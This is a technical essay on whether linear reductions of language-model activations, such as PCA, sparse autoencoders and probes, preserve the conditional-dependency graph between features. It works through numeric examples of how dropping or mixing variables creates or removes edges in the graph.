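# Do linear projections of neural activations preserve the conditional dependencies between features?

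## What is a dependency graph, and why draw one over a model's features?

A dependency graph shows how the variables in a set are related. Each variable is a node, and an edge joins two variables if knowing one helps predict the other even when the values of all the rest are known. Statisticians draw such graphs for genes, medical symptoms and economic data. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to draw them for language models, with the model's "features" as the nodes. They almost always reduce the network's internal state to a manageable set of quantities first, usually by linear projection (taking weighted sums of the numbers in that state), and then look for relations among those quantities. These relations may differ from the ones that held before the reduction.

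### Activations, features and readouts

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the stream at any layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, so a vector from a late layer combines contributions from many components.

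A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation as roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They can then measure a feature with a readout, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but this measurement can be inaccurate. Under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than an activation has entries, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and other features affect a feature's readout. For example, if two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.1, the second feature at strength 5 adds 0.5 to the readout of the first.

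The view that features are directions is only partly right. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Among their counterexamples to the strong version, some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and a single weighted sum recovers only one coordinate of a circle. How well a linear readout works also depends on how one defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the experimenters defined the feature as "my stone" or "your stone" instead.

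Three tools for reducing activations come up throughout the literature.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers keep the first few directions and discard the others. The method uses no labels and no information about what a direction means.

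A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry of the resulting sparse code is called a latent, and researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to predict a property from activations. Researchers choose the property before training the probe, whereas PCA and SAEs produce directions that researchers must interpret afterwards.

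### Correlation and conditional independence

Consider three features of a passage of text: whether it comes from a recipe, whether it contains a unit of measure, and whether it contains an imperative verb. In an invented corpus of 1,000 passages, half come from recipes. Units appear in 80% of the recipe passages and 20% of the others, and imperatives appear at the same rates. Within each half, units and imperatives occur independently of each other.

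Then 320 recipe passages and 20 others contain both a unit and an imperative. The total is 340, whereas independence across the whole corpus would give 250. A passage with a unit has a 68% chance of containing an imperative, and a passage without one has a 32% chance. The correlation is 0.36. But a reader who already knows that the passage is a recipe learns nothing about imperatives from the word "grams", because the chance of an imperative is 80% with or without it. Units and imperatives are conditionally independent given the recipe feature, which means that once its value is known, neither gives any information about the other. The recipe feature accounts for all of their correlation.

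### The precision matrix

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. The covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair, with the variances on the diagonal. Its inverse is the precision matrix, written K below. *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) makes the usual distinction that covariance mixes direct and indirect dependencies, while precision, for Gaussian data, encodes the conditional ones.

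To regress a variable out of another is to subtract from the second its best linear prediction from the first. The partial correlation of two variables is the correlation of what is left of them after one regresses out all the others, which is how *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) defines it. The same number comes straight from the precision matrix, by a formula that *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) states for variables i and j:

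ρᵢⱼ = −Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ Kⱼⱼ)

The partial correlation between two features is minus their off-diagonal entry in K, divided by the square root of the product of their diagonal entries. In the recipe example, once each feature is rescaled to variance 1, the diagonal entries of K are 2.125 for the recipe feature and 1.5625 for each of the other two. The partial correlations for each pair are as follows.

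| Pair | Correlation | Entry of K | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| recipe, unit | 0.60 | −0.94 | 0.51 |
| recipe, imperative | 0.60 | −0.94 | 0.51 |
| unit, imperative | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs correlate, but the dependency graph has two edges, and both run to the recipe feature.

*Gaussian Graphical Models* (Uhler, 2017) shows that inverting the two-by-two block of K for a pair of Gaussian variables gives the covariance matrix of that pair given all the remaining variables. Inverting a two-by-two matrix swaps the diagonal entries and flips the sign of the off-diagonal ones, up to a common factor, which explains the minus sign in the formula. An off-diagonal entry of zero stays zero. Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so a zero in K means that the pair is independent given all the rest, and a nonzero entry means that it is not.

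With real data, an estimated entry is almost never exactly zero. Researchers therefore often use the graphical lasso, a fitting method that penalises nonzero entries and pushes the small ones to zero. The number of edges in the graph then depends partly on the strength of the penalty they choose.

For non-Gaussian variables, a zero in K still means a zero partial correlation, as *Property testing in graphical models* (2024) points out. But partial correlation concerns only linear prediction, so it can be zero for variables that are conditionally dependent and nonzero for variables that are conditionally independent.

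A graph drawn from the inverse covariance matrix can miss a dependence. Suppose a corpus of addition exercises uses random whole numbers, and the three features are whether the first number is odd, whether the second is odd, and whether the sum is odd. Any two of these features are independent, so the covariance matrix and its inverse are both diagonal and the graph has no edges, even though any two features determine the third. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) notes more generally that outside the Gaussian case, zero partial correlation is not equivalent to conditional independence.

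A partial correlation can also be nonzero when two features are conditionally independent. Suppose that people's names and polite formulas are both common at the opening and close of a letter and rare in its body, and that at any given position the two are independent. Code the position as −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and let the density of each feature equal the square of the position plus independent noise of variance 2/9. The correlation between the densities is 0.5. Neither density has a linear relationship with position, so regressing position out removes nothing, and the partial correlation is still 0.5. According to *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014), conditional independence does imply a zero partial correlation if the regression on the conditioning variables is linear. The recipe example meets this condition, because any prediction from a single yes-or-no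 variable is linear.

Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, described the general relationship between conditional independence and the inverse covariance matrix as unresolved for non-Gaussian models. They proved that for discrete variables whose graph is a tree (no loops), the inverse of a suitably extended covariance matrix does match the graph's structure. The non-Gaussian case matters for language models because SAE latents are zero on most tokens, so their distributions are far from Gaussian.

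### What researchers want from the graph

SAEs can produce millions of latents, and a list of that length is hard to use. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) criticize such lists for scattering related ideas across many units without showing how the units relate. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) have a similar motive in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, since SAEs can locate concepts but do not show how those concepts interact during reasoning.

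A graph drawn from plain correlations would have too many edges, because every latent that responds to recipes correlates with every other. Biologists met this problem earlier. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) describes a family of methods that use partial correlations to control for indirect effects between genes, in the hope that the remaining edges are the regulatory ones.

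A graph might also expose redundancy. Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which an SAE's latents fail to match features one to one. Two latents may duplicate each other. A latent in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A specific latent may also absorb part of a general one, as when a latent for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a latent for that particular word activates instead. Latents related in these ways should depend on each other even after accounting for all the other latents, and *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* proposes using its published graphs to study splitting and merging.

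The most ambitious use of a dependency graph is to guess at the model's own structure. In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of components or features, together with the flow of information that produces a behaviour. Finding circuits by experimenting on the model takes a lot of computation when there are many latents. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes them using sparse linear regression instead.

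An example from genetics gives some idea of how good such guesses can be. In *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling*, Drton and Maathuis (2016) estimated a dependency graph for 87 regulatory genes of the bacterium *E. coli* from 804 samples. Its 352 edges included 24 of the 124 interactions that biologists already knew. Random guessing would do as well with a probability of about 1.5 in 10,000, so the graph contains real information about the biology. But it misses four in five of the known interactions, and more than nine in ten of its edges match none of them. The graph therefore seems usable as a source of hypotheses but poor as a description of how the genes interact.

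### The full graph and the faithful map

Judging a graph drawn after reduction requires something to compare it with. The full graph is the dependency graph over all the features under study, before anyone discards anything. A created edge appears after the reduction and is absent from the full graph. A lost edge belongs to the full graph and is missing after the reduction. A faithful map is a reduced graph with no created and no lost edges among the features it shows. (Drton and Maathuis use "faithfulness" in its older sense, for a match between a graph and the independencies in a distribution. The comparison here is between two graphs.)

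In the recipe example, suppose a researcher marginalises out the recipe feature, which means dropping it and keeping the joint distribution of the other two. With no recipe feature to condition on, the correlation of 0.36 between units and imperatives becomes an edge. This edge counts as created because it is absent from the three-feature graph.

The same edge is correct if the full graph it is compared with never included the recipe feature. The full graph depends on which features we include as nodes, and there is no obvious complete list. A larger SAE splits features that a smaller one keeps whole, and Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) treats a nonzero partial correlation as proof that no other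 variable can explain the correlation away, but this is right only for variables in the graph. A hidden variable, one that affects the data but was not measured, may still explain it.

### Dependence in the text and computation in the model

Even a perfect full graph describes only the statistical dependencies between features over a body of text, so it doesn't show whether the model computes one feature from another.

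Recipes contain units of measure because people write them that way. A model might recognise "grams" from the token alone, without using any recipe feature, and the graph would still have an edge between the "grams" and recipe features. Restricting the corpus to recipes makes the recipe feature constant and removes the edge, even though the model's weights stay the same.

An edge can also join two features only because they feed into the same computation. Suppose a model reads two independent numbers, each with variance 1, and represents their sum with independent error, also of variance 1. The partial correlation of the two numbers given the represented sum is −0.5, so the graph joins them, though the model computes neither from the other. Drton and Maathuis give the general rule that turning a diagram of causes and effects into a dependency graph joins any two direct causes of the same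 effect. The odd-and-even exercises show the reverse case, in which a model computes whether the sum is odd from the other two features, but the precision matrix does not reflect that computation.

Many graphs are drawn at a single layer, which creates a further difficulty. A transformer computes from earlier layers to later ones, so an edge between two features read from the same activation cannot represent a step the model takes at that point. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) instead connects latents in adjacent layers. It acknowledges a tradeoff with earlier work, which computed causal relations between the latents active on one prompt. Its own measures are only correlational, but they require less computation and cover the data in general.

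*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) rates two latents being active together as weak evidence about mechanism, and notes that a useful predictor need not be a variable the model uses. Barez and colleagues make the same point about probes, because activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To find out whether a model uses one feature to compute another, researchers have to change the first feature while the model is running and measure the effect on the second.

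## How does leaving a variable out create or remove dependencies?

Dropping a variable does not change the covariances of the others. If a researcher deletes the recipe feature from the earlier example, units and imperatives still have a correlation of 0.36. But any entry of the precision matrix may change, because each entry describes a pair of variables given all the others, and there are now fewer others to condition on. Edges of the graph may therefore appear or disappear.

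### The rule for dropping variables

Let O stand for the variables we keep (observed) and H for those we drop (hidden). Sorting the precision matrix K in that order gives a block K_OO for pairs of kept variables, a block K_HH for pairs of dropped ones, and a block K_OH for the links between the two groups, with K_HO as its transpose. The probability density of Gaussian variables with mean zero is proportional to exp(−½ xᵀKx), where x is the vector of their values. Written out in blocks,

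xᵀKx = x_Oᵀ K_OO x_O + 2 x_Oᵀ K_OH x_H + x_Hᵀ K_HH x_H

Marginalising means integrating the density over all values of x_H. To do so, we complete the square, which gathers everything that involves x_H into a single quadratic term centred on −K_HH⁻¹ K_HO x_O. The integral of that term is the same whatever the value of x_O, so it drops out as a constant. What remains is a Gaussian density for the kept variables, with precision matrix

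K_new = K_OO − K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO

Mathematicians call this expression a Schur complement. When we drop only one variable h, the entry for a pair i and j becomes

new Kᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Kᵢₕ Kⱼₕ / Kₕₕ

If either i or j has no link to h, their entry does not change. If both are linked to h, the entry changes by the product of the two links divided by h's diagonal entry. Dropping a variable therefore links its neighbours to each other, unless the old entry and the change cancel.

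The algebra works for any invertible covariance matrix. In the recipe example, the entry between units and imperatives goes from 0 to −0.9375²/2.125, or about −0.41, and the diagonal entries fall to about 1.15, which again gives the correlation of 0.36. As with any precision matrix, the result describes only partial correlations when the variables are not Gaussian.

### A created edge

Take three variables with the following precision matrix.

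| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| H | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A and B each have a partial correlation of 0.5 with H and zero with each other. One system that produces this matrix has H as a common cause of A and B. In that system, H has variance 2, and A and B each equal half of H plus independent noise of variance 1.

Dropping H changes the entry between A and B to 0 − (−0.5)(−0.5)/1 = −0.25, and both diagonal entries to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The partial correlation is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. No other variables remain, so this is also the ordinary correlation. The two-variable graph therefore has an edge between A and B that the three-variable graph lacks.

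Dropping variables can create a link between two kept variables even if they share no dropped neighbour. In a chain of four variables, A–H₁–H₂–B, whose precision matrix has diagonal entries of 1 and links of −0.5, dropping H₁ and H₂ leaves A and B with a correlation of 0.25, although neither dropped variable is linked to both. Castillo, Ferrándiz and Sanmartín (2013) proved the general rule in *Marginalizing in Undirected Graph and Hypergraph Models*. For each connected group of dropped variables, all the kept neighbours of that group are joined to one another. The resulting graph contains every edge that the kept variables can have, though cancellation may remove some.

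Under this rule, dropping one variable from a small graph can leave every remaining pair joined. *A Junction Tree Framework for Undirected Graphical Model Selection* (2013) gives the example of four variables in a ring, where dropping any one leaves the other three all joined to each other.

Under this rule, an edge in the reduced graph does not show whether the full graph had the same edge. In an example from Castillo and colleagues, variables 1 and 3 are both neighbours of a dropped variable 2. Dropping 2 joins 1 and 3, so the reduced graph is the same whether or not the full graph had an edge between them. The size of the partial correlation may differ between the two cases, but someone who sees only the kept variables has nothing to compare it with.

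### A lost edge

If the entry between A and B in the matrix above is 0.25 instead of 0, A and B have a partial correlation of −0.25 when H is in the graph. Dropping H changes their entry to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so A and B are independent and their edge disappears.

An ordinary system can produce this result without carefully chosen numbers. Let A and B be independent, each with variance 4/3, and let their common effect be H = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise of variance 1. For a given value of H, a high A makes a high B less likely because A already accounts for more of H, so the partial correlation between A and B is negative. If H is left out, A and B carry no information about each other.

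The cancellation doesn't depend on the weights. If H = aA + bB + noise of variance s², the entry between A and B is ab/s², and their links to H are −a/s² and −b/s². The correction is the product of those links divided by H's diagonal entry, 1/s², which is also ab/s². With weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and noise of variance 1, the entry and the correction are both 0.24.

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula that explains why. It applies to systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise of variance 1. To get the precision entry for a pair, multiply the two weights leading into each common effect, add up these products, and subtract the weight of any direct effect between the pair. If A and B have no direct effect on each other, their edge comes only from their common effects, and dropping the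 common effect H removes the term it contributed.

A researcher might prefer to lose such an edge, even though the reduced graph is then not a faithful map. In the earlier example of a model that reads two numbers and represents their sum, the edge between the two numbers exists only because the sum is in the graph. The graph without that edge is less misleading to someone who wants to know what the model computes from what.

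### Coincidence and structure

Other cancellations do depend on the exact weights. The lost-edge matrix also describes a system in which A affects H with weight 0.5, H affects B with weight 0.5, and A affects B directly with weight −0.25. In this system, A and the noise in H both have variance 4/3, and the noise in B has variance 1. The indirect effect of A on B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the direct effect cancels it. If the weight of A on H rises to 0.6, A and B acquire a correlation of 0.05. In the common-effect system, the same change leaves A and B independent. Both systems have the same precision matrix at the original weights, so no amount of data on A, B and H at those weights can distinguish the two systems.

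A diagram of causes and effects does distinguish the two systems. In *Faithlessness in Gaussian graphical models*, Drton, Henckel and colleagues (2024) use the "trek rule", which calculates the covariance of two variables by adding up a contribution from each trek between them. A trek starts at one variable, goes backwards along the arrows to a source, and then goes forwards to the other variable (either part may be empty). It contributes the product of its arrows' weights and its source's noise variance. In the common-effect system, the arrows from A and B collide at H, so no trek joins A to B and their covariance is zero for any weights. In the second system, there are two treks, and their contributions happen to add up to zero.

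An edge between two variables that comes from conditioning on their common effect can remain after the common effect is dropped if a variable downstream of it stays in the graph, because that variable also carries information about it. Suppose the first system has a fourth variable D, equal to H plus independent noise of variance 1. Dropping H while keeping D changes the partial correlation between A and B from −0.25 to −0.14. An SAE can have several latents for nearly the same property, so dropping one of them may only weaken an edge of this kind.

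Exact cancellation by coincidence has probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous range, but Uhler and colleagues found that near-cancellation is common. They simulated random systems of ten variables with about two neighbours each and weights between −1 and 1. In about 90% of these systems, at least one pair had a nonzero partial correlation below 0.01 given some subset of the other variables. In about 70%, at least one was below 0.001. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.01, so a graph estimated from that much data could easily miss such dependencies.

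These percentages overstate the risk for a single map. They cover every pair and every possible conditioning set, whereas a dependency graph uses one conditioning set per pair, and some of the small values come from weights that were already small. When Uhler and colleagues kept the weights away from zero, the problem shrank considerably in tree-shaped systems, where only one path joins each pair and so nothing can cancel. It hardly shrank in systems with many loops.

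Random weights may also be a poor guide to real systems. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancelling paths are "very likely" in engineered and evolved systems because such systems regulate themselves. In their example, one gene affects a second both directly and through a third, and the indirect effect offsets the direct one, which keeps the second gene's activity stable. We know of no reason why training would rule out cancelling paths in a language model, but the gene example is not evidence that training produces them.

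Dropping variables from a Gaussian distribution never removes an edge between the remaining variables if every off-diagonal entry of K is zero or negative. *Maximum likelihood estimation in Gaussian models under total positivity* (2017) notes that this condition means all partial correlations are zero or positive. The product of two links to a dropped variable is then never negative, so the correction can only lower the other off-diagonal entries or leave them unchanged. The new matrix has the same property, so the argument applies again to the next variable we drop. Dropping variables can still create edges under this condition, as the created-edge example shows.

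Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues (2015), in *Total positivity in Markov structures*, tested how restrictive the condition is by drawing 100,000 random correlation matrices of each size. It held for 5,004 of the three-variable matrices, 90 of the four-variable ones and none of the five-variable ones. Real data can come closer to meeting it. In the exam marks of 88 students in five mathematical subjects, they found only one negative partial correlation, of −0.00001. A common ability that raises all the marks would produce a pattern like this. Features of text seem less likely to meet the condition because many of them exclude each other. For example, a passage in French is usually not also in German.

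### Dropping a variable and regressing it out

Regressing H out of A and B has a different effect from dropping H. For Gaussian variables, the remainders vary just as A and B do when H is fixed. With x_H fixed, the only quadratic term in x_O in the exponent is x_Oᵀ K_OO x_O, so the precision matrix of the remainders is K_OO, with no correction. *Learning Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Models* (Meng, Eriksson and Hero, 2014) states the same identity in terms of covariances. The partial correlation of A and B in the two examples is as follows.

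| Example | H in the graph | H dropped | H regressed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created edge | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Lost edge | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

A researcher who wants a smaller graph without created or lost edges could therefore regress out the unwanted variables first and draw the graph on the remainders. (Concept erasure, which strips a chosen property out of a model's activations, has a related aim.)

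However, this requires a measurement of H, so a researcher who doesn't know that H exists has only the middle column of the table. A poor measurement only partly fixes the problem. In the created-edge example, suppose the readout for H contains independent noise of variance 2, equal to the variance of H. Regressing out this readout lowers the correlation between A and B from 0.33 to 0.20, so more than half of the created dependence remains. Readouts from a language model probably have some noise of this kind, because other features interfere with them.

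### Sparse plus low-rank

The rank of the correction term, K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO, is at most the number of dropped variables, however many variables we keep. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. If we drop one variable, every row of the correction is a multiple of the same list of numbers, which are that variable's links to the kept variables. If we drop several, every row is a linear combination of such lists, one for each dropped variable.

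If the full graph has few edges, K_OO is mostly zeros. The new precision matrix is K_OO minus a low-rank matrix that may have no zeros, so it is generally not sparse, as Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010) point out in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*. Meng and colleagues give the price of oil as an example of a variable whose omission can have this effect, since it affects the share prices of many airlines at once.

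Dropping a single feature can create many edges. Suppose that 100 kept features have no edges among themselves, but each has a link of −0.09 to a feature we drop, and all the diagonal entries are 1. Dropping that feature joins every pair of kept features, which creates 4,950 edges, each with a partial correlation of about 0.008. These edges are weak because K must be a valid precision matrix, which here means that the squares of the 100 links must sum to less than 1. If the links are equal, every created partial correlation must be below 1/99. If the dropped feature has only three equally linked neighbours, the created partial correlations can be nearly 1/2.

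A hidden variable with many weak links therefore adds many faint edges, and a threshold or the graphical lasso may remove many of them. One with two or three strong links distorts a map more, because the edges it creates look just like real ones. Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, measures this difference with a "spikiness" ratio, which is lowest when the correction has the same value in every entry and highest when it is concentrated in a single entry. A concentrated correction is both sparse and low-rank, so the data do not determine whether it belongs to the sparse or the low-rank part of the new matrix. Methods for recovering the sparse part, including the one Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose, therefore need the effect of the hidden variables to be spread over many of the kept variables.

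The difference can be large in real data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues fitted two graphs to 216 monthly returns for 84 large American companies. A standard sparse graph had 646 edges, while one that allowed for five hidden variables had 135, the strongest of which joined plausible pairs such as AT&T and Verizon. The second model also fitted the data more closely, with fewer parameters. The exact counts depend on the chosen penalties, and nobody observed the hidden variables, so we cannot treat 135 of the 646 edges as real and the other 511 as created by the omission. Still, many of the edges in the first graph probably reflect movements of the whole market or of large sectors.

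Five hidden variables are few compared with 84 companies, but maps of a language model's features will often leave out more variables than they include. Vinyes and Obozinski (2018), in *Learning the effect of latent variables in Gaussian Graphical models*, assume, like the other work on this decomposition, that there are few hidden variables. If a researcher picks 100 latents from an SAE with 16,000, the number of dropped variables is 15,900. The correction's rank can't exceed that number, but this adds no constraint, because the correction is a 100-by-100 matrix and its rank can't exceed 100 anyway. The correction may therefore have any rank up to 100, so the low-rank form doesn't help separate created edges from those of the full graph.

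## What changes when a direction is discarded instead of a variable?

The rule for dropping variables applies when the variables we keep are unchanged. A linear projection usually replaces them with weighted sums of the original variables. For example, if a researcher keeps only the sum of two features, the projection discards their difference, but both features still contribute to what remains.

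Any projection that discards a direction can be split into two steps. The first replaces the original variables with an equal number of weighted sums, including the ones the researcher wants to keep. This loses no information, but it can change the graph of conditional dependencies on its own. The second step drops the other sums, and here the rule for dropping variables applies.

### Changing coordinates

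Let x be a vector of Gaussian variables with covariance matrix Σ and precision matrix K. Let y = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, so that each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The covariance matrix of y is AΣAᵀ, and inverting it gives

K_y = A⁻ᵀ K A⁻¹

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. A zero in K generally doesn't produce a zero in K_y. Take two independent variables with variances 4 and 1. Their sum and their difference each have variance 5, and the covariance of the two is 4 − 1 = 3, so they have a correlation of 0.6. The original pair has no edge and the new pair has one, although each pair determines the other.

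A suitable A can produce any graph. If M is any valid precision matrix of the same size as K, setting A = M^(−1/2) K^(1/2) gives K_y = M. The same activations can therefore have an empty graph in one coordinate system and a complete graph in another, so the dependency graph of an activation space is defined only once the variables are chosen. Rescaling or reordering the variables never changes which pairs have an edge, but most other transformations do.

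### Which variables?

The design of a transformer doesn't single out the individual entries of the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. One can therefore apply an invertible transformation to the stream, adjust those matrices to compensate, and get a model with different activations but the same outputs. For the many models that rescale each activation by its overall size (RMSNorm), *ARO* (2026) derives the exact equivalence for rotations only. Rotations are enough to change the graph, since the sum and difference above are, up to scale and sign, a 45-degree rotation of the original pair.

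In a trained model whose residual stream has 1,280 entries, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. Yet rotating the weights of a model with RMSNorm had almost no effect on its performance. They then trained a model in which the layers computed in one coordinate system and the stream used another, and the extreme values appeared only in the layers' system. They tentatively attribute these values to the training algorithm, Adam, which scales its updates separately for each entry. If they are right, an entry's extreme values are no reason to treat it as a feature.

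Named readouts avoid this problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that changing the activation from h to Ah leaves a readout's value unchanged if its weights change from w to A⁻ᵀw. A graph over a fixed set of readouts is therefore the same in every coordinate system. The direction along which a feature adds to the activation instead changes from v to Av. Directions and readout weights are thus different kinds of object, even though both are lists of d numbers, and a feature's own direction may be a poor choice of weights for measuring it.

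For example, suppose that two independent features have variances of 1 and 25, and that their unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.1. If these directions are used as readout weights, the two readouts have a correlation of about 0.47, because each includes some of the other feature. Subtracting a tenth of the second readout from the first removes the second feature and leaves 0.99 times the first. Subtracting a tenth of the original first readout from the second likewise removes the first feature, so the corrected readouts are independent. An exact correction for all the features requires that no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others', which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

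Another option is to use neurons as the nodes, meaning the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the neurons' inputs would generally change what the network computes. These coordinates are therefore not arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of this for two simple nonlinear functions. If two networks' activations match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, then every neuron used for the task in one network must match a single neuron in the other, up to rescaling.

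A graph over all the neurons in an MLP discards none of that MLP's variables. Researchers have often avoided neurons because many respond to several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looks instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. It finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in an open model have a single computational role, or one that far outweighs the others.

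These results make neurons more plausible as nodes, but neurons still don't correspond one to one with features. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name John when the text is about either the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. An edge between two neurons therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to a dependence between two features.

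### Keeping the wrong sum

Even after we have named the variables, a projection can create edges by keeping the wrong combination of them. Suppose a and b are independent features with variance 1, and two other features, Y and Z, each equal a + 2b plus independent noise of variance 1. Y and Z then have a correlation of 5/6, or about 0.83. Given both a and b, only the noise terms remain, so Y and Z are conditionally independent.

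If a researcher keeps Y and Z but only one weighted sum of a and b, regressing out that sum leaves an amount R of the original variance of a + 2b, which is 5. Y and Z share this remaining variance, and each also has its own noise, so their partial correlation is R/(R + 1). The sum a + b has variance 2 and covariance 3 with a + 2b, so regressing it out removes 3²/2 = 4.5. This leaves R = 0.5 and a partial correlation of 1/3. The partial correlation depends on which weighted sum the researcher keeps.

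| Kept from a and b | R | Partial correlation of Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| both a and b | 0 | 0 |
| a + 2b | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| b | 1 | 0.50 |
| a | 4 | 0.80 |
| nothing | 5 | 0.83 |

The two-step view explains why keeping a + b differs from keeping a + 2b. If the researcher keeps s = a + b, we can use s and b as coordinates in place of a and b. Y and Z each equal s + b plus noise, so b is still a common cause of both when s is known. In these coordinates, b has a link of −1 to each of Y and Z and a diagonal entry of 4. Dropping b changes the entry between Y and Z from 0 to −1/4 and their diagonal entries from 1 to 3/4. If the researcher keeps s = a + 2b, Y and Z each equal s plus noise. The discarded coordinate has no link to either, so dropping it creates no edge between them.

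A single weighted sum of a and b can thus replace both features without creating an edge between Y and Z, but the joint distribution of a and b doesn't determine which weights to use. Their variance is the same in every direction, and the weights must match how Y and Z depend on a and b.

Keeping approximately the right direction may not be enough. If the kept direction is at an angle θ to a + 2b, then R = 5 sin²θ. At a cosine of 0.99, the partial correlation is 0.09, which a researcher might ignore. But if the part that Y and Z share had variance 100 instead of 5, the same angle would leave a partial correlation of 0.67, so errors in direction matter most for the features with the strongest effects.

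In some data, the weights match automatically. For example, bulk measurements of gene activity add up each gene's activity over many cells. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves that these totals keep the conditional independences found within the cells when the system is linear, but this is hard to guarantee when it is nonlinear. If the activity of genes Y and Z depends on gene X with the same weights in every cell, the totals for Y and Z depend on X only through X's total. The weights don't match in the example above, because a + b gives a and b equal weights and Y and Z do not.

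Projection can also lose edges. A feature equal to a − b plus independent noise depends on both a and b, but it is independent of a + b. A researcher who keeps only a + b will find no edge between that sum and the feature.

### More readouts than dimensions

A further problem is that readouts have no precision matrix when they outnumber the activation's entries. Let the activation have d entries and covariance matrix Σ, and let the columns of a matrix W contain the weights of m readouts. The readouts then have covariance matrix WᵀΣW. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any of its factors, so this m × m matrix has rank at most d and has no inverse if m is greater than d.

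Suppose a model with a 1,280-entry residual stream represents 16,000 features, and a researcher takes a linear readout of each. The readouts' covariance matrix has rank at most 1,280, so at least 14,720 linearly independent combinations of the readouts never vary. Collecting more text doesn't change this, because these combinations are constant for every possible activation.

Defining partial correlations through regression doesn't avoid the problem. Assume that any d of the readouts are linearly independent. With d + 1 readouts, regressing out all but two leaves only one dimension, so the two residuals are proportional and every partial correlation is 1 or −1. With d + 2 or more, the other readouts determine both members of the pair exactly, so both residuals are zero and their correlation is undefined.

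Software may still return a graph, because a common fix for a matrix without an inverse is to add a small constant to its diagonal entries. The directions with no variance then dominate the inverse, and if Σ itself has an inverse, these directions depend only on W. As the constant shrinks, the partial correlations therefore approach values that don't depend on Σ.

For example, let a and b each have variance 1, and take four readouts equal to a, b, a + b and a − b. Even if a and b have a correlation of 0.9, adding 0.001 to the diagonal of the readouts' covariance matrix gives a partial correlation between them of about 0.0008. The partial correlation between a and a + b is about 0.71. The graph would look almost the same if a and b were independent, because it describes how the readouts overlap and contains almost no information about the data.

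The limit matters most where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this happens in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Researchers could keep d or fewer readouts from the stream, but the remaining features would then be hidden variables.

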